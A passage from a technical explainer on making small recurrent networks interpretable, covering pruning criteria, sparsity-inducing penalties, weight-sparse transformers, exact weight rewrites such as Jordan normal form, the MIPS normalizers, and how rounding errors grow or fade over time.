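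The ranking can go wrong for a neuron like O3, which has almost no influence on the output. Its input weight of 0.579 is larger than the 0.490 weight through which O2 reads the stored bit, and its bias of 1.187 is the largest of the four output neurons.

An edge's contribution is its weight times the signal it carries, so the size of the weight alone is a poor guide to which edges can be deleted. A weight of 0.05 on a signal that varies between 0 and 40 can move the next total by 2, while a weight of 1 on a signal that varies between 0 and 0.01 can move it by only 0.01. The problem is especially serious in ReLU networks because their signals have no upper limit. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows this with a rescaling that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. It multiplies a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights by any positive number and divides the outgoing weights by the same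 number. With a factor of 100, an outgoing weight of 0.5 becomes 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 would now delete the edge even though its contribution is the same.

The paper proves that this rescaling does not change one score, the variance of a neuron's output multiplied by the sum of its squared outgoing weights, because the two changes of scale cancel. Ameo networks need such a correction less because their signals stay roughly between −1 and 1.

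Small weights can also matter in a recurrent network because their effects can add up over many steps. Primozic's network for checking whether parentheses balance tracks nesting depth by moving a stored value up or down by about 0.04 per symbol. If a single edge with a weight of 0.04 produces those changes, deleting all weights below 0.05 removes the network's ability to track depth.

### Measuring the effect on the output

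The alternative is to remove an edge, run the network and see how much the output changes. ACDC, an automated method for finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour, deletes an edge if this change is below a threshold. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) compared ACDC with a method that takes less compute and estimates the effect of each edge from gradients instead of testing it. The comparison used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model whose graph has about 32,000 edges.

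ACDC needed between 3,401 and 19,940 runs of the model for each behaviour. For continuing a date range with a later year, it found a sufficient circuit of 84 edges, while the gradient-based method, which takes less computation, needed 100. For completing the documentation of a Python function, ACDC kept 502 edges and the gradient-based method kept 2,000. Khadka cites earlier evidence that the gradient estimates correlate only weakly with an edge's true effect. Testing each edge directly in a bonsai network with 14 edges takes only 14 tests, so saving computation is no reason to rely on weight size instead.

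Measuring an edge's effect also requires choosing a value to replace the missing signal. Clipping replaces it with zero. If a signal is nearly always 0.9 and its edge has a weight of 0.5, clipping the edge lowers the next total by about 0.45. The edge then looks important, even though adding 0.45 to the bias could replace it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) avoids this problem by replacing each deleted node's output with its average.

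Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) make the most direct comparison for recurrent networks in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*. They trained 24 networks on eight tasks that require memory, such as estimating a time interval, and then deleted 10% to 80% of the recurrent weights without any retraining. Their method, noise-prune, feeds noise into the network and measures how pairs of neurons fluctuate, without using the network's output. If two neurons with a positive connection fluctuate almost identically, they probably share information by other routes, so the connection gets a low score. For a positive weight, the score is the weight times the variance of the difference between the two neurons' activities.

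Deleting the connections with the lowest scores preserved about 75% of the original accuracy, averaged over the pruning levels, compared with 69% for magnitude pruning. The full method preserved 86%. It keeps connections at random, using their scores as probabilities, and strengthens the ones it keeps to compensate for the deleted ones. When Senthil and Chaudhuri used weight sizes as the probabilities instead, the result was almost as good, so compensating for deleted connections helped more than choosing better which ones to delete. The drawback for an auditor is that the remaining edges no longer have the weights that training produced.

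### Two harmless deletions that do harm together

Consider a node that should report the previous bit. It outputs +1 if its total is positive and −1 otherwise. Two neurons, P and Q, each send it a copy of the previous bit with a weight of 0.4, and a leftover edge sends it the current bit with a weight of 0.3. Suppose the previous bit was +1 and the current bit is −1:

| Deleted edges | Total | Output |
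|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 | +1, correct |
| P's | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | +1, correct |
| Q's | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | +1, correct |
| P's and Q's | −0.3 | −1, wrong |

Testing every edge once and then deleting all those that seem harmless removes both copies. The node then outputs the current bit, which is wrong whenever the two bits differ. Deleting one edge at a time and retesting the rest avoids this, because Q's edge becomes essential once P's is deleted. Khadka's pruning system rescores the remaining edges after each choice for the same reason.

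A threshold on weight size can remove the leftover edge here, but it has to keep or delete both copies because their weights are equal. Keeping both is safe but leaves one more edge than the node needs. Senthil and Chaudhuri describe how a strict threshold can similarly delete a whole group of redundant connections when the network needs a few of them. O2 and O4 in the delay network are a redundant pair. Either one alone gives outputs with the right signs, but if both are deleted, the output is always zero.

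### What each step keeps and loses

| Step | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the graph | Every output for every input | Nothing |
| Clipping weights and biases | Right answers on the tested inputs | Contributions from small weights and biases |
| Rounding | Right answers on the tested inputs | Exact sizes of weights, biases and initial states |
| Deleting unreached nodes | Every output of the clipped, rounded graph | Nothing |

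The tests in the second and third steps compare the graph with the intended function rather than with the trained network, so a graph can pass them without reproducing the network's rare mistakes.

The delay network also loses a slight dependence on older inputs. In the trained network, R's weight of −0.00017 on the stored value lets the input from two steps back affect what R stores next. With the straight-line Ameo, reversing that older input changes the final output by about 0.0004. An auditor relying on the graph would wrongly conclude that nothing older than the previous input can affect the output.

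An effect of that size is harmless in the delay network, but it could build up in a neuron that adds each new input to its stored value. With an input weight of 0.0004, a thousand inputs of +1 in a row would raise the stored value by 0.4. A thousand random inputs of +1 and −1 would mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.01, so a graph without that edge could easily pass random tests.

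## Training a network so that few connections remain

Pruning can only delete weights that a trained network can do without, and an ordinary network may not have any. In the dense network for the previous-bit task, deleting any one of the eight weights gives wrong outputs for the input 1, 0, 0, so a search that removes one weight at a time cannot make its first deletion. Yet deleting five particular weights together leaves a network that is correct for every input. The three remaining weights carry the input into q, q into p with its sign reversed, and p to the output with its sign reversed again. Clipping by size would never produce this network, because all three have a size of 1, while the deleted weights include a 4, a 2 and a −2.

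A computer can try all 256 combinations of deletions here, but each extra weight doubles the number, and in a larger network the remaining weights may need new values as well. Changing what training aims for is more practical. Ordinary training measures only errors, and by that measure the dense and sparse networks are equally good. A regularizer adds a second term:

total loss = error + λ · penalty

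The penalty depends on the weights, and λ sets how much it counts. If sparse networks have a lower penalty, training has a reason to prefer them. (Michaud and colleagues' search for the smallest network reduces the number of neurons instead.)

### A penalty that spares large weights

The usual penalty for encouraging sparsity is L1, the sum of the weights' absolute values. Its gradient has the same magnitude for every nonzero weight, so it can push an unneeded weight all the way to zero. The gradient of L2, the sum of the squared weights, shrinks as the weight does, so L2 tends to leave many small weights.

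Primozic had little success with L1 and suspected that Ameo was the reason, since it needs fairly large weights to represent logic gates. The L1 penalty on a useful weight of 1.5 is fifteen times the penalty on a weight of 0.1. The neuron that computes "a ? b : c" has weights of −1, 3 and 2, so it adds as much to the penalty as sixty leftover weights of 0.1. Somebody who wants a readable graph would much rather remove those sixty edges than the neuron's three.

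The quantity to minimize is really the number of nonzero weights, but gradient descent can't use a plain count, which doesn't change as a weight shrinks until the weight reaches zero. Primozic's penalty is a smooth approximation to a count. For a weight w, it is

0.1 · [tanh(100(|w| − 0.1)) + 1] + 0.001 · |w|

The code averages this over each table of weights. The first part is a step centred on the threshold of 0.1, and the steepness of 100 makes the step narrow. The second part is a small L1 term.

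| Weight | Step term | L1 term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 0.10000 | 0.00010 | 0.10010 |
| 0.15 | 0.19999 | 0.00015 | 0.20014 |
| 1.5 | 0.20000 | 0.00150 | 0.20150 |

The penalty on a weight of 1.5 is less than 1% larger than the penalty on a weight of 0.15. The penalty on the three weights of the conditional is now about a tenth of the penalty on the sixty leftover weights.

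The penalty would not work well without its small L1 term. The step term is almost flat except near 0.1. Moving a useless weight from 0.5 to zero would reduce the penalty by 0.2, but the step term gives the weight no detectable push in that direction. The L1 term has a slope of 0.001 everywhere, so it can slowly move the weight down to the step, where the slope is 10. Below about 0.05 the step is nearly flat again, and the L1 term moves the weight the rest of the way. Primozic trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight that affects nothing else can move at a reasonable speed even if its gradient is tiny.

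### The late drop

Even with the new penalty, Primozic's networks usually reached perfect accuracy within 5 to 15 minutes, but stopping there gave graphs that were still too messy to understand. Then Primozic left a run going while out for a few hours. The penalty stayed flat for thousands of batches and then suddenly fell, while the error remained almost exactly zero.

Primozic compared this to grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often suddenly, starts to get new examples right. In both cases the change comes long after the training error has stopped improving. But a bonsai network trains on newly generated examples throughout, and it already handled new ones correctly before the drop. Because it moved from one correct solution to a sparser one, Primozic left open whether this was "true" grokking.

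The drop appeared only under certain training conditions, which Primozic found similar to those in an earlier LessWrong post on grokking. Two of the possible explanations concern the training settings. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, and this momentum may carry the network through a stretch of higher loss to a better solution, though Primozic had no data to support this. Small batches may also help because their random variation, which large batches average away, can knock the network out of a poor solution.

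Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) give better evidence that a weak penalty can cause a long delay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, they show that gradient descent with a small L1 penalty can produce grokking if a sparse solution generalizes. They also report that a small penalty can improve generalization but makes training take longer. This fits Primozic's experience, though their result concerns networks that start by memorizing.

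The shape of Primozic's penalty could also explain part of the plateau. If a useless weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, its penalty falls by only 0.15%, from 0.2005 to 0.2002. Nearly all of the remaining penalty disappears as the weight shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05. Weights could therefore shrink steadily for thousands of batches while the plotted penalty hardly moved, then dropped suddenly when many of them reached that range. Plotting the weights would show whether this happened.

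Training and clipping removed over 90% of the weights from most of the bonsai networks. Primozic did not run a controlled comparison, such as training the same networks from the same starting points with L1 and with the new penalty, so Ameo, the altered cell, the trainable initial states and the longer runs could all have contributed to the sparsity. Primozic also restarted training many times until a run began from good initial weights, so the published graphs don't show what a typical run produces.

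### Gradients, evolution and counting bits

In the comments on *growing bonsai networks with rnns*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and independent researcher, suggested changing most of this procedure.

The biggest proposed change was to replace gradient descent with evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score best. It needs no gradients, so it could use any activation function, add or remove connections directly, and produce many different solutions to compare. Gwern argued that gradients have little advantage for tiny networks with unlimited data, and recommended methods such as NEAT, which evolves a network's wiring along with its weights. Primozic liked the idea but didn't know the field well. Primozic had earlier used Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints, to search for Ameo weights for logic gates, but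 went back to brute force after it ran for hours without finding any.

Gwern also recommended training a large network without regularization at first and pruning it later, since large networks are easier to optimize. Primozic instead started with a strong penalty and weakened it over time. Gwern replied that this sounded like "bruteforcing a bad strategy" and that a search should normally explore before it settles on a solution.

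The third suggestion was to penalize the number of bits needed to describe the network. Gwern worried about large weights because they can take a lot of information to specify. Primozic answered that "large" here meant anything above 1, and that whole-number weights can represent nearly all the logic gates. Gwern then asked why the weights shouldn't be binary.

Lan, Geyer and colleagues had already combined evolutionary search with counting bits in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). They scored each network by adding the number of bits needed to describe it to the number needed to encode the training data using its predictions. A larger network therefore scored better only if its predictions saved more bits than its description added. They stored each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 took few bits, while 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, took many even though it is a smaller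 number. The search started with 125,000 random networks and ran for 25,000 generations.

One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets. After training on 500 strings, the best evolved network gave every illegal symbol a probability below 0.5% at every step of the test. The best RNN trained by gradient descent did so at only 10.8% of steps. The evolved networks were also small enough that the team could prove some of them correct for inputs of any length. But with only 100 training strings, the evolved network's score on this task fell to 69.9%. The two approaches also differed in objective, search method and available architectures, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference in results.

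Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, isolate the objective. They gave an evolutionary search a network that already solved the task perfectly, then checked whether each objective kept it. These are the results for balanced brackets:

| Objective | Bits to describe the network | Test loss above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
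| Starting network | 113 | 0.0% |
| Error plus total bits | 113 | 0.1% |
| Error plus L1 | 753 | 7.5% |
| Error plus L2 | 1,140 | 10.7% |
| Error only, with a size limit | 353 | 15.1% |

L1 did much less damage when the search could change only the weights and biases, as in Primozic's training. That search produced a 259-bit network with a loss 1.1% above the optimum. L1 doesn't penalize extra neurons or numbers with many digits, so it does little to keep the network simple when the search can add neurons.

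In a separate test, Abudy and colleagues trained the perfect networks further with gradient descent. On balanced brackets, the loss rose from 0.8% above the optimum to 5.0% with an L1 penalty and to 1.0% without a penalty. They used only one penalty strength, λ = 1, and a weaker penalty might have raised the loss less. They did not test a step-shaped penalty like Primozic's.

These experiments are stronger evidence for Gwern's advice to count bits than for his advice to abandon gradients. Abudy and colleagues' searches began with the answer, so they reveal little about how easily evolution finds one. The bit count has no usable gradient. The evolutionary runs took up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores, while the gradient runs took under an hour on a personal computer. Evolution can also fail because the search is inadequate. Abudy and colleagues give this as the reason Lan and colleagues'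 method did not perfectly learn to balance two kinds of brackets.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The best evidence that sparse training helps at a larger scale comes from language models. In November 2025, OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study of transformers trained on Python code. The results don't transfer directly to RNNs because transformers use attention, which takes weighted averages over earlier positions in the text, instead of carrying a hidden state from step to step.

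OpenAI's team replaced the penalty with a hard limit. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the limit usually tightens over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A zeroed weight still receives gradients, so it can return if it becomes useful. Every nonzero weight counts equally toward the limit, whether it is 0.1 or 1.5.

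This schedule is closer to Gwern's advice than to Primozic's practice, since it leaves the network dense at first. For the largest and sparsest models, the team got better results by reducing the number of nonzero weights over 80% of training. They usually kept at least four nonzero weights per neuron, because neurons that lose nearly all their connections tend to stop working permanently.

To measure readability, the team wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still do each one. When a sparse model and a dense model had the same overall prediction quality, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. It detects an opening quotation mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that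 information to the end of the string.

Sparsity makes a model of a given size worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both prediction and readability, but sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. OpenAI's team had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) says that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

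### Finding a bug by reading the circuit

Another of OpenAI's circuits determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One part of the model detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages the detector's output over all the text so far, and a second head identifies the list as nested if the average is high.

A reader can see that this method can fail on long lists. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1 and every other symbol as 0. A ten-symbol nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2, and a ten-symbol flat list with one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 symbols with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05 and the method classifies it as flat.

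When the researchers made nested lists longer, the full model, not just the pruned circuit, began to choose one bracket instead of two. Longer lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. The researchers also predicted the opposite mistake, and caused it by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. These results are stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used the circuit to predict failures on inputs they had not used to find it.

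The circuit is still hard to find by inspecting the whole model. A simplified drawing of it has only four edges, but the six main channels have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network. Parts that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217 edges. The researchers thought the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models gave smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks, but only two of the sparse models did so on the third. Drori then set a nonsense task in which the model had to produce "is" instead of "he" after a male name and "when" instead of "she" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although there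 was no reason for the model to have learned such a rule. A circuit for the sensible version needed about ten nodes.

Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. A search that deletes enough nodes can create behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Drori also replaced deleted nodes with zero, where OpenAI used averages, and later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for the sensible task. The objection is weaker for the bracket circuit, since predictions based on it held for the unpruned model.

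*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines individual weights rather than circuits. The researchers set a weight to zero and record where in a text the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule describing those places. To test the rule on new text, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

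Rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model. In the fairest comparison, between two of Drori's models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to explain, but most nonzero weights still have no short explanation that passes the test.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit how many neurons are active instead of how many weights are nonzero. In their main model, at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward part can be active at a time. They looked for a circuit that reproduced each of 15 individual predictions, and for 14 of them they found one with at most 50 neurons. The median was 12 neurons. Limiting active neurons makes a single prediction easier to follow, but a drawing of the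 whole model would still be dense because different inputs activate different neurons.

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described readability as hard to preserve in sparsely trained models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing dense model instead of training a sparse one from scratch. It approximates each of the model's weight tables as the product of two sparse tables. This inserts a layer of new units between the old inputs and outputs, and each new unit has only a few connections. At equal fidelity to the original model, circuits made from these units usually needed fewer edges than circuits from the other methods tested.

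Yan and colleagues tested this on models with up to 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one table at a time in the largest. When they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward tables in GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated, and they had to retrain the nonzero values to repair the model. In an RNN, errors from a single table could also build up over time.

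## Rewriting and rounding the weights

A dense network can sometimes become sparser without retraining. For the previous-bit task, a person could replace the dense network's weights with the equivalent sparse ones. This is an exact rewrite, a change of weights that leaves every output the same, so it can't break the network as pruning can. Rounding usually comes afterwards, and it does change the outputs.

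### Why simple algorithms get random-looking weights

Training usually ends with messy weights because they far outnumber the tidy weights that compute the same function. Michaud and colleagues found that RNNs tend to store whole numbers as a regular grid of hidden states, but the grid is usually skewed and shifted. They think this happens because skewed grids far outnumber straight ones and the next layer can easily undo the skew.

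*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts part of this freedom, noting that a layer of d ReLU neurons has d scales that can vary freely, one per neuron, and d! possible orders of the neurons. For sixteen neurons, d! is about 21 trillion.

However, equivalent weights don't explain all the variety. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 tanh RNNs on four tasks, such as comparing two values across a delay. On harder versions of the tasks, the hidden states of different networks changed over time in more similar ways, but their recurrent weights differed more, even ignoring the order of the neurons. The networks also gave different outputs on sequences twice as long as those in training, so no exact rewrite could turn them all into the same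 network. An L1 penalty made the networks' weights, hidden states and outputs more alike.

### Scaling, flipping and reordering neurons

Scaling a ReLU neuron by c, the rewrite that can mislead magnitude pruning, is exact because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. For a neuron with incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight u:

(u/c)·ReLU(cwx + cb) = (u/c)·c·ReLU(wx + b) = u·ReLU(wx + b)

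*Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues, 2016) shows that scaling neuron j by cⱼ and neuron k by cₖ multiplies the recurrent weight from k to j by cⱼ/cₖ. A self-loop starts and ends at the same neuron, so this scaling leaves its weight unchanged.

Take the one-neuron network hₜ = ReLU(0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 0.2) with yₜ = 2hₜ. Scaling by c = 2 gives

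hₜ = ReLU(0.5hₜ₋₁ + 2xₜ − 0.4), yₜ = hₜ

The inputs 1, 0 still produce 1.6 and 0.4. If the initial state isn't zero, it has to double too.

A tanh neuron can't be rescaled freely, but its sign can be flipped, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The straight-line version of Ameo has the same symmetry. Primozic's delay network stores each input with its sign reversed, which flipping R corrects. The flip changes R's input weight from 1.570 to −1.570 and reverses the signs of the initial state and the weights from S to O2 and O4. S then has the same sign as `state` in the equivalent program.

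These rewrites make the constants easier to read, but they never remove an edge, because the same weights are zero before and after. They should also be done only after training. *Path-SGD* (2015) points out that gradient descent can update two equivalent networks very differently. For example, y = u·ReLU(wx) outputs 1 for an input of 1 both when w = u = 1 and when w = 100 and u = 0.01. Suppose the correct output is 0 and the loss is half the squared error. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes the first network's output to 0.81 and the second's to about −999.

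### Turning a dense recurrence into self-loops

Removing edges requires mixing neurons, which is always possible if the recurrence is linear, that is, if it has no activation function:

hₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + Vxₜ + b

yₜ = Uhₜ + c

Here c is the output bias. Let A be any invertible matrix, and let h′ = Ah be the new hidden state. Multiplying the first equation by A and replacing hₜ₋₁ with A⁻¹h′ₜ₋₁ gives

h′ₜ = (AWA⁻¹)h′ₜ₋₁ + (AV)xₜ + Ab

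yₜ = (UA⁻¹)h′ₜ + c

This is another linear RNN with the same outputs if it starts from Ah₀. The aim is to choose A so that AWA⁻¹ has as few nonzero entries as possible.

Consider a network with two neurons, p and q, that start at zero and have no biases:

pₜ = 0.75pₜ₋₁ + 0.25qₜ₋₁ + 1.5xₜ

qₜ = 0.25pₜ₋₁ + 0.75qₜ₋₁ + 0.5xₜ

yₜ = 1.5pₜ − 0.5qₜ

All eight weights are nonzero, and it is hard to see what the network does. Now replace p and q with their average, s = (p + q)/2, and their difference, d = p − q. In matrix form:

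```
W = [0.75  0.25]    A = [0.5   0.5]    AWA⁻¹ = [1   0  ]
    [0.25  0.75]        [1    −1  ]            [0   0.5]
```

The rewritten network is

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + xₜ

dₜ = 0.5dₜ₋₁ + xₜ

yₜ = sₜ + dₜ

Each node now feeds back only into itself. Node s keeps a running sum of the inputs, while d loses half of its value at each step. For the inputs 1, 0, 0, both versions output 2, 1.5 and 1.25. The self-loop weights, 1 and 0.5, are the eigenvalues of W, and finding A is called diagonalizing W. This means finding mixtures of neurons that W only multiplies by a fixed number at each time step.

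The drawback is that s and d do not correspond to individual neurons. Each combines p and q, so deleting neuron p from the original network is not equivalent to deleting either node. The rewrite loses no information, since the original values can be recovered as p = s + d/2 and q = s − d/2.

### Delays and rotations

Some matrices can't be diagonalized. Liao (2024), in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, gives the simplest example, a 2-by-2 matrix with a single 1 above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This matrix describes a delay, in which one node passes its value to another and does not retain it. Separate self-loops can't do this, because a self-loop with weight λ repeats an input at strengths λ, λ², λ³ and so on, and no weighted sum of such sequences is 1 after one step and 0 at every later step.

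Jordan normal form is the nearest alternative. It arranges the memory into self-loops and chains, and a node in a chain also feeds the next one with a weight of 1. Every square matrix has such a form, though some of the numbers may be complex. The dense previous-bit network shows how useful it is:

pₜ = 2pₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₁ + xₜ

qₜ = 4pₜ₋₁ − 2qₜ₋₁ + xₜ

yₜ = qₜ − pₜ

Let a = 2p − q and b = q − p. Substituting the equations for p and q gives aₜ = xₜ, bₜ = aₜ₋₁ and yₜ = bₜ, which is exactly the sparse network. This requires no search through combinations of deletions, and the result is correct for every input.

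Complex numbers appear when the memory rotates. A network that repeatedly replaces (a, b) with (−b, a) returns to its starting state every four steps. Its self-loops would have weights of i and −i, where i is the square root of −1. A readable graph instead uses two nodes that feed each other.

### Why this fails for most nonlinear neurons

Mixing works only if doing it before the activation gives the same result as doing it after. With ReLU, the results usually differ. For totals of 1 and −1, adding the activated values gives 1 + 0 = 1, while activating the sum gives ReLU(0) = 0.

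*Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, by Albertini and Sontag, proves that for nearly all networks with tanh or similar activations and no biases, the only changes that preserve both size and outputs are flipping the signs of neurons and reordering them. A network with n neurons therefore has 2ⁿ·n! equivalent versions of the same size, or eight for two neurons, whereas a linear recurrence has infinitely many. Because sign flips and reordering don't create zero weights, any sparser network of the same size as a dense tanh network of this kind must give different outputs for some input.

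ReLU allows more rewrites when a group of neurons never receives a negative total on any permitted input. Their ReLUs then do nothing, so a person can remove the ReLUs and treat that part of the network as linear. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) classifies every exact rewrite, but only for networks with one hidden layer and no recurrence.

### The five normalizers in MIPS

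MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) is the system that Michaud and colleagues built to turn trained RNNs into Python. Before it groups the hidden states and searches for formulas, it applies five normalizers, always in the same order:

1. Whitening mixes and rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in every direction over the training data. This makes the next calculation less sensitive to numerical errors. The next step then undoes the even spread.
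2. The Jordan step arranges the recurrence into self-loops, chains and rotating pairs.
3. The Toeplitz step simplifies how the input enters each chain. Take the chain uₜ = vₜ₋₁ + 3xₜ, vₜ = 2xₜ, in which the input enters twice. Let v′ = v/2 and u′ = u/2 − 3v/4. Then v′ₜ = xₜ and u′ₜ = v′ₜ₋₁, so the input enters only once, with a weight of 1.
4. De-biasing moves constants out of the memory. If bₜ = aₜ₋₁ + 3, yₜ = bₜ and no other node reads b, the 3 can move to the output, which gives bₜ = aₜ₋₁ and yₜ = bₜ + 3.
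5. Quantization rounds every weight and bias that is within 0.01 of a whole number. A weight of 0.995 becomes 1, but 0.5 stays as it is.

The first three steps are exact because MIPS applies each mixture in one place and its inverse in another. De-biasing is exact if the recurrence passes on none of the constant, but MIPS also removes a constant when the recurrence passes on less than a tenth of it. Quantization is the only step meant to change the numbers without compensating elsewhere.

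Mixing is exact even for the nonlinear networks in MIPS. The function that updates the memory contains ReLUs but ends in a linear layer, so that layer can apply A and the first layers that read the memory can apply A⁻¹. But this doesn't guarantee a simpler network. Of the networks Michaud and colleagues found for 62 tasks, only 24 have a linear recurrence. For the other 38, MIPS chooses the mixture as if the ReLUs weren't there, so the mixture may not separate anything.

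The Jordan step also has to tolerate imperfect training. Suppose a network has learned a one-step delay, except that a stray weight of 0.0001 leads from the end of the chain back to its start:

uₜ = vₜ₋₁

vₜ = 0.0001uₜ₋₁ + xₜ

yₜ = uₜ

This recurrence can be diagonalized, and the result is

gₜ = 0.01gₜ₋₁ + 50xₜ

kₜ = −0.01kₜ₋₁ − 50xₜ

yₜ = gₜ + kₜ

The rewrite is exact but much harder to read. An input of 1 sets g to 50 and k to −50, which sum to 0. At the next step both are 0.5, and their sum is the delayed 1. MIPS avoids this by treating eigenvalues within 0.7 of each other as equal. It then keeps the chain, and quantization can round the stray weight to zero.

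A margin of 0.7 is large, but the eigenvalues of long chains are very sensitive to small changes in the weights. In a chain of five nodes, a stray weight of only 0.001 from the end to the start changes all five eigenvalues from 0 to numbers of size 0.25. The margin works well for tasks whose ideal eigenvalues are 0 and 1, such as remembering recent numbers or adding up all of them. But it would treat the eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 in the network with neurons p and q as equal, so MIPS might not separate that network's two self-loops.

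### Adding the last five numbers

Sum_Last5 is a task in which the network must output the sum of the five most recent inputs. The trained network is entirely linear and has five hidden values. These are the programs that MIPS produced without and with the normalizers, where each new value depends only on the current input x and the old values:

| | Without normalizers | With normalizers |
|---|---|---|
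| Starting values | a = 198, b = −11, c = −3, d = 483, e = 0 | All 0 |
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output, from the new values | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

Both programs are correct. Given a single 1 followed by zeros, each outputs 1 five times and then 0. In the first program, this output depends on cancellations among 13 connections between stored values. The second has four such connections and is plainly a queue, in which each number moves along one place per step and drops out after five. The output formula grows from one variable to five, but the number of edges falls from 16 to 10, and all the added constants disappear.

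Liao attributes the simpler recurrence to the Jordan step. The Toeplitz and de-biasing steps reduced the number of places where x appears and the number of terms needed for the output, and quantization made all the variables whole numbers. On some other tasks, MIPS produced a correct program only with the normalizers.

The tidy program is more accurate than the network it came from. The network's test loss on Sum_Last5 was 0.00887, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.13 in the sum. Rounding each output to the nearest whole number hides errors of that size.

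### How rounding errors change over time

Rounding can affect a stored value or a weight. An error in a stored value is the simpler case. Suppose a neuron has a self-loop with weight w and no further input. If the neuron is linear, each step multiplies the error by w. With tanh, the effect also depends on the stored value. This is what happens to an initial error of 0.01:

| Neuron | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
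|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, w = 2 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 10.24 |
| Linear, w = 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Linear, w = 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| Tanh, w = 2, storing about 0.96 | 0.0017 | 0.000001 | Almost 0 |

The tanh neuron corrects the error even though its weight is above 1. It has two stable values, about 0.96 and −0.96, and the curve is so flat there that each step reduces a small error to about a sixth of its size. This makes tanh good at storing bits. But near zero, the same neuron roughly doubles any difference at each step. A stored value of 0.004 grows to about 0.95 in ten steps, but rounding it to 0 keeps it at 0 forever.

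ReLU is flat only for negative inputs. It removes a small error when the total input is negative, but positive values can keep growing, and Neyshabur and colleagues warn that ReLU RNNs can amplify even a small change over many steps.

When several linear neurons feed each other, the eigenvalues determine whether an error fades or remains. In the network with p and q, an error of 0.1 in p alone changes s by 0.05 and d by 0.1. The error in d fades while the one in s remains, so p and q both end up wrong by 0.05. The self-loops in the rewritten graph show which errors last.

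Rounding a weight is different because it introduces a new error at every step. Suppose a network adds up its inputs with hₜ = 0.995hₜ₋₁ + xₜ and rounds its output to the nearest whole number. After ten inputs of 1, h is 9.78, so the output is correctly 10. The first mistake comes at the fifteenth 1, when h is 14.49 and the output is 14. MIPS would round 0.995 to 1, which gives the right total at every length but no longer reproduces the network's mistakes. A test on lists of ten 1s would not reveal the difference between the network and the rounded version.

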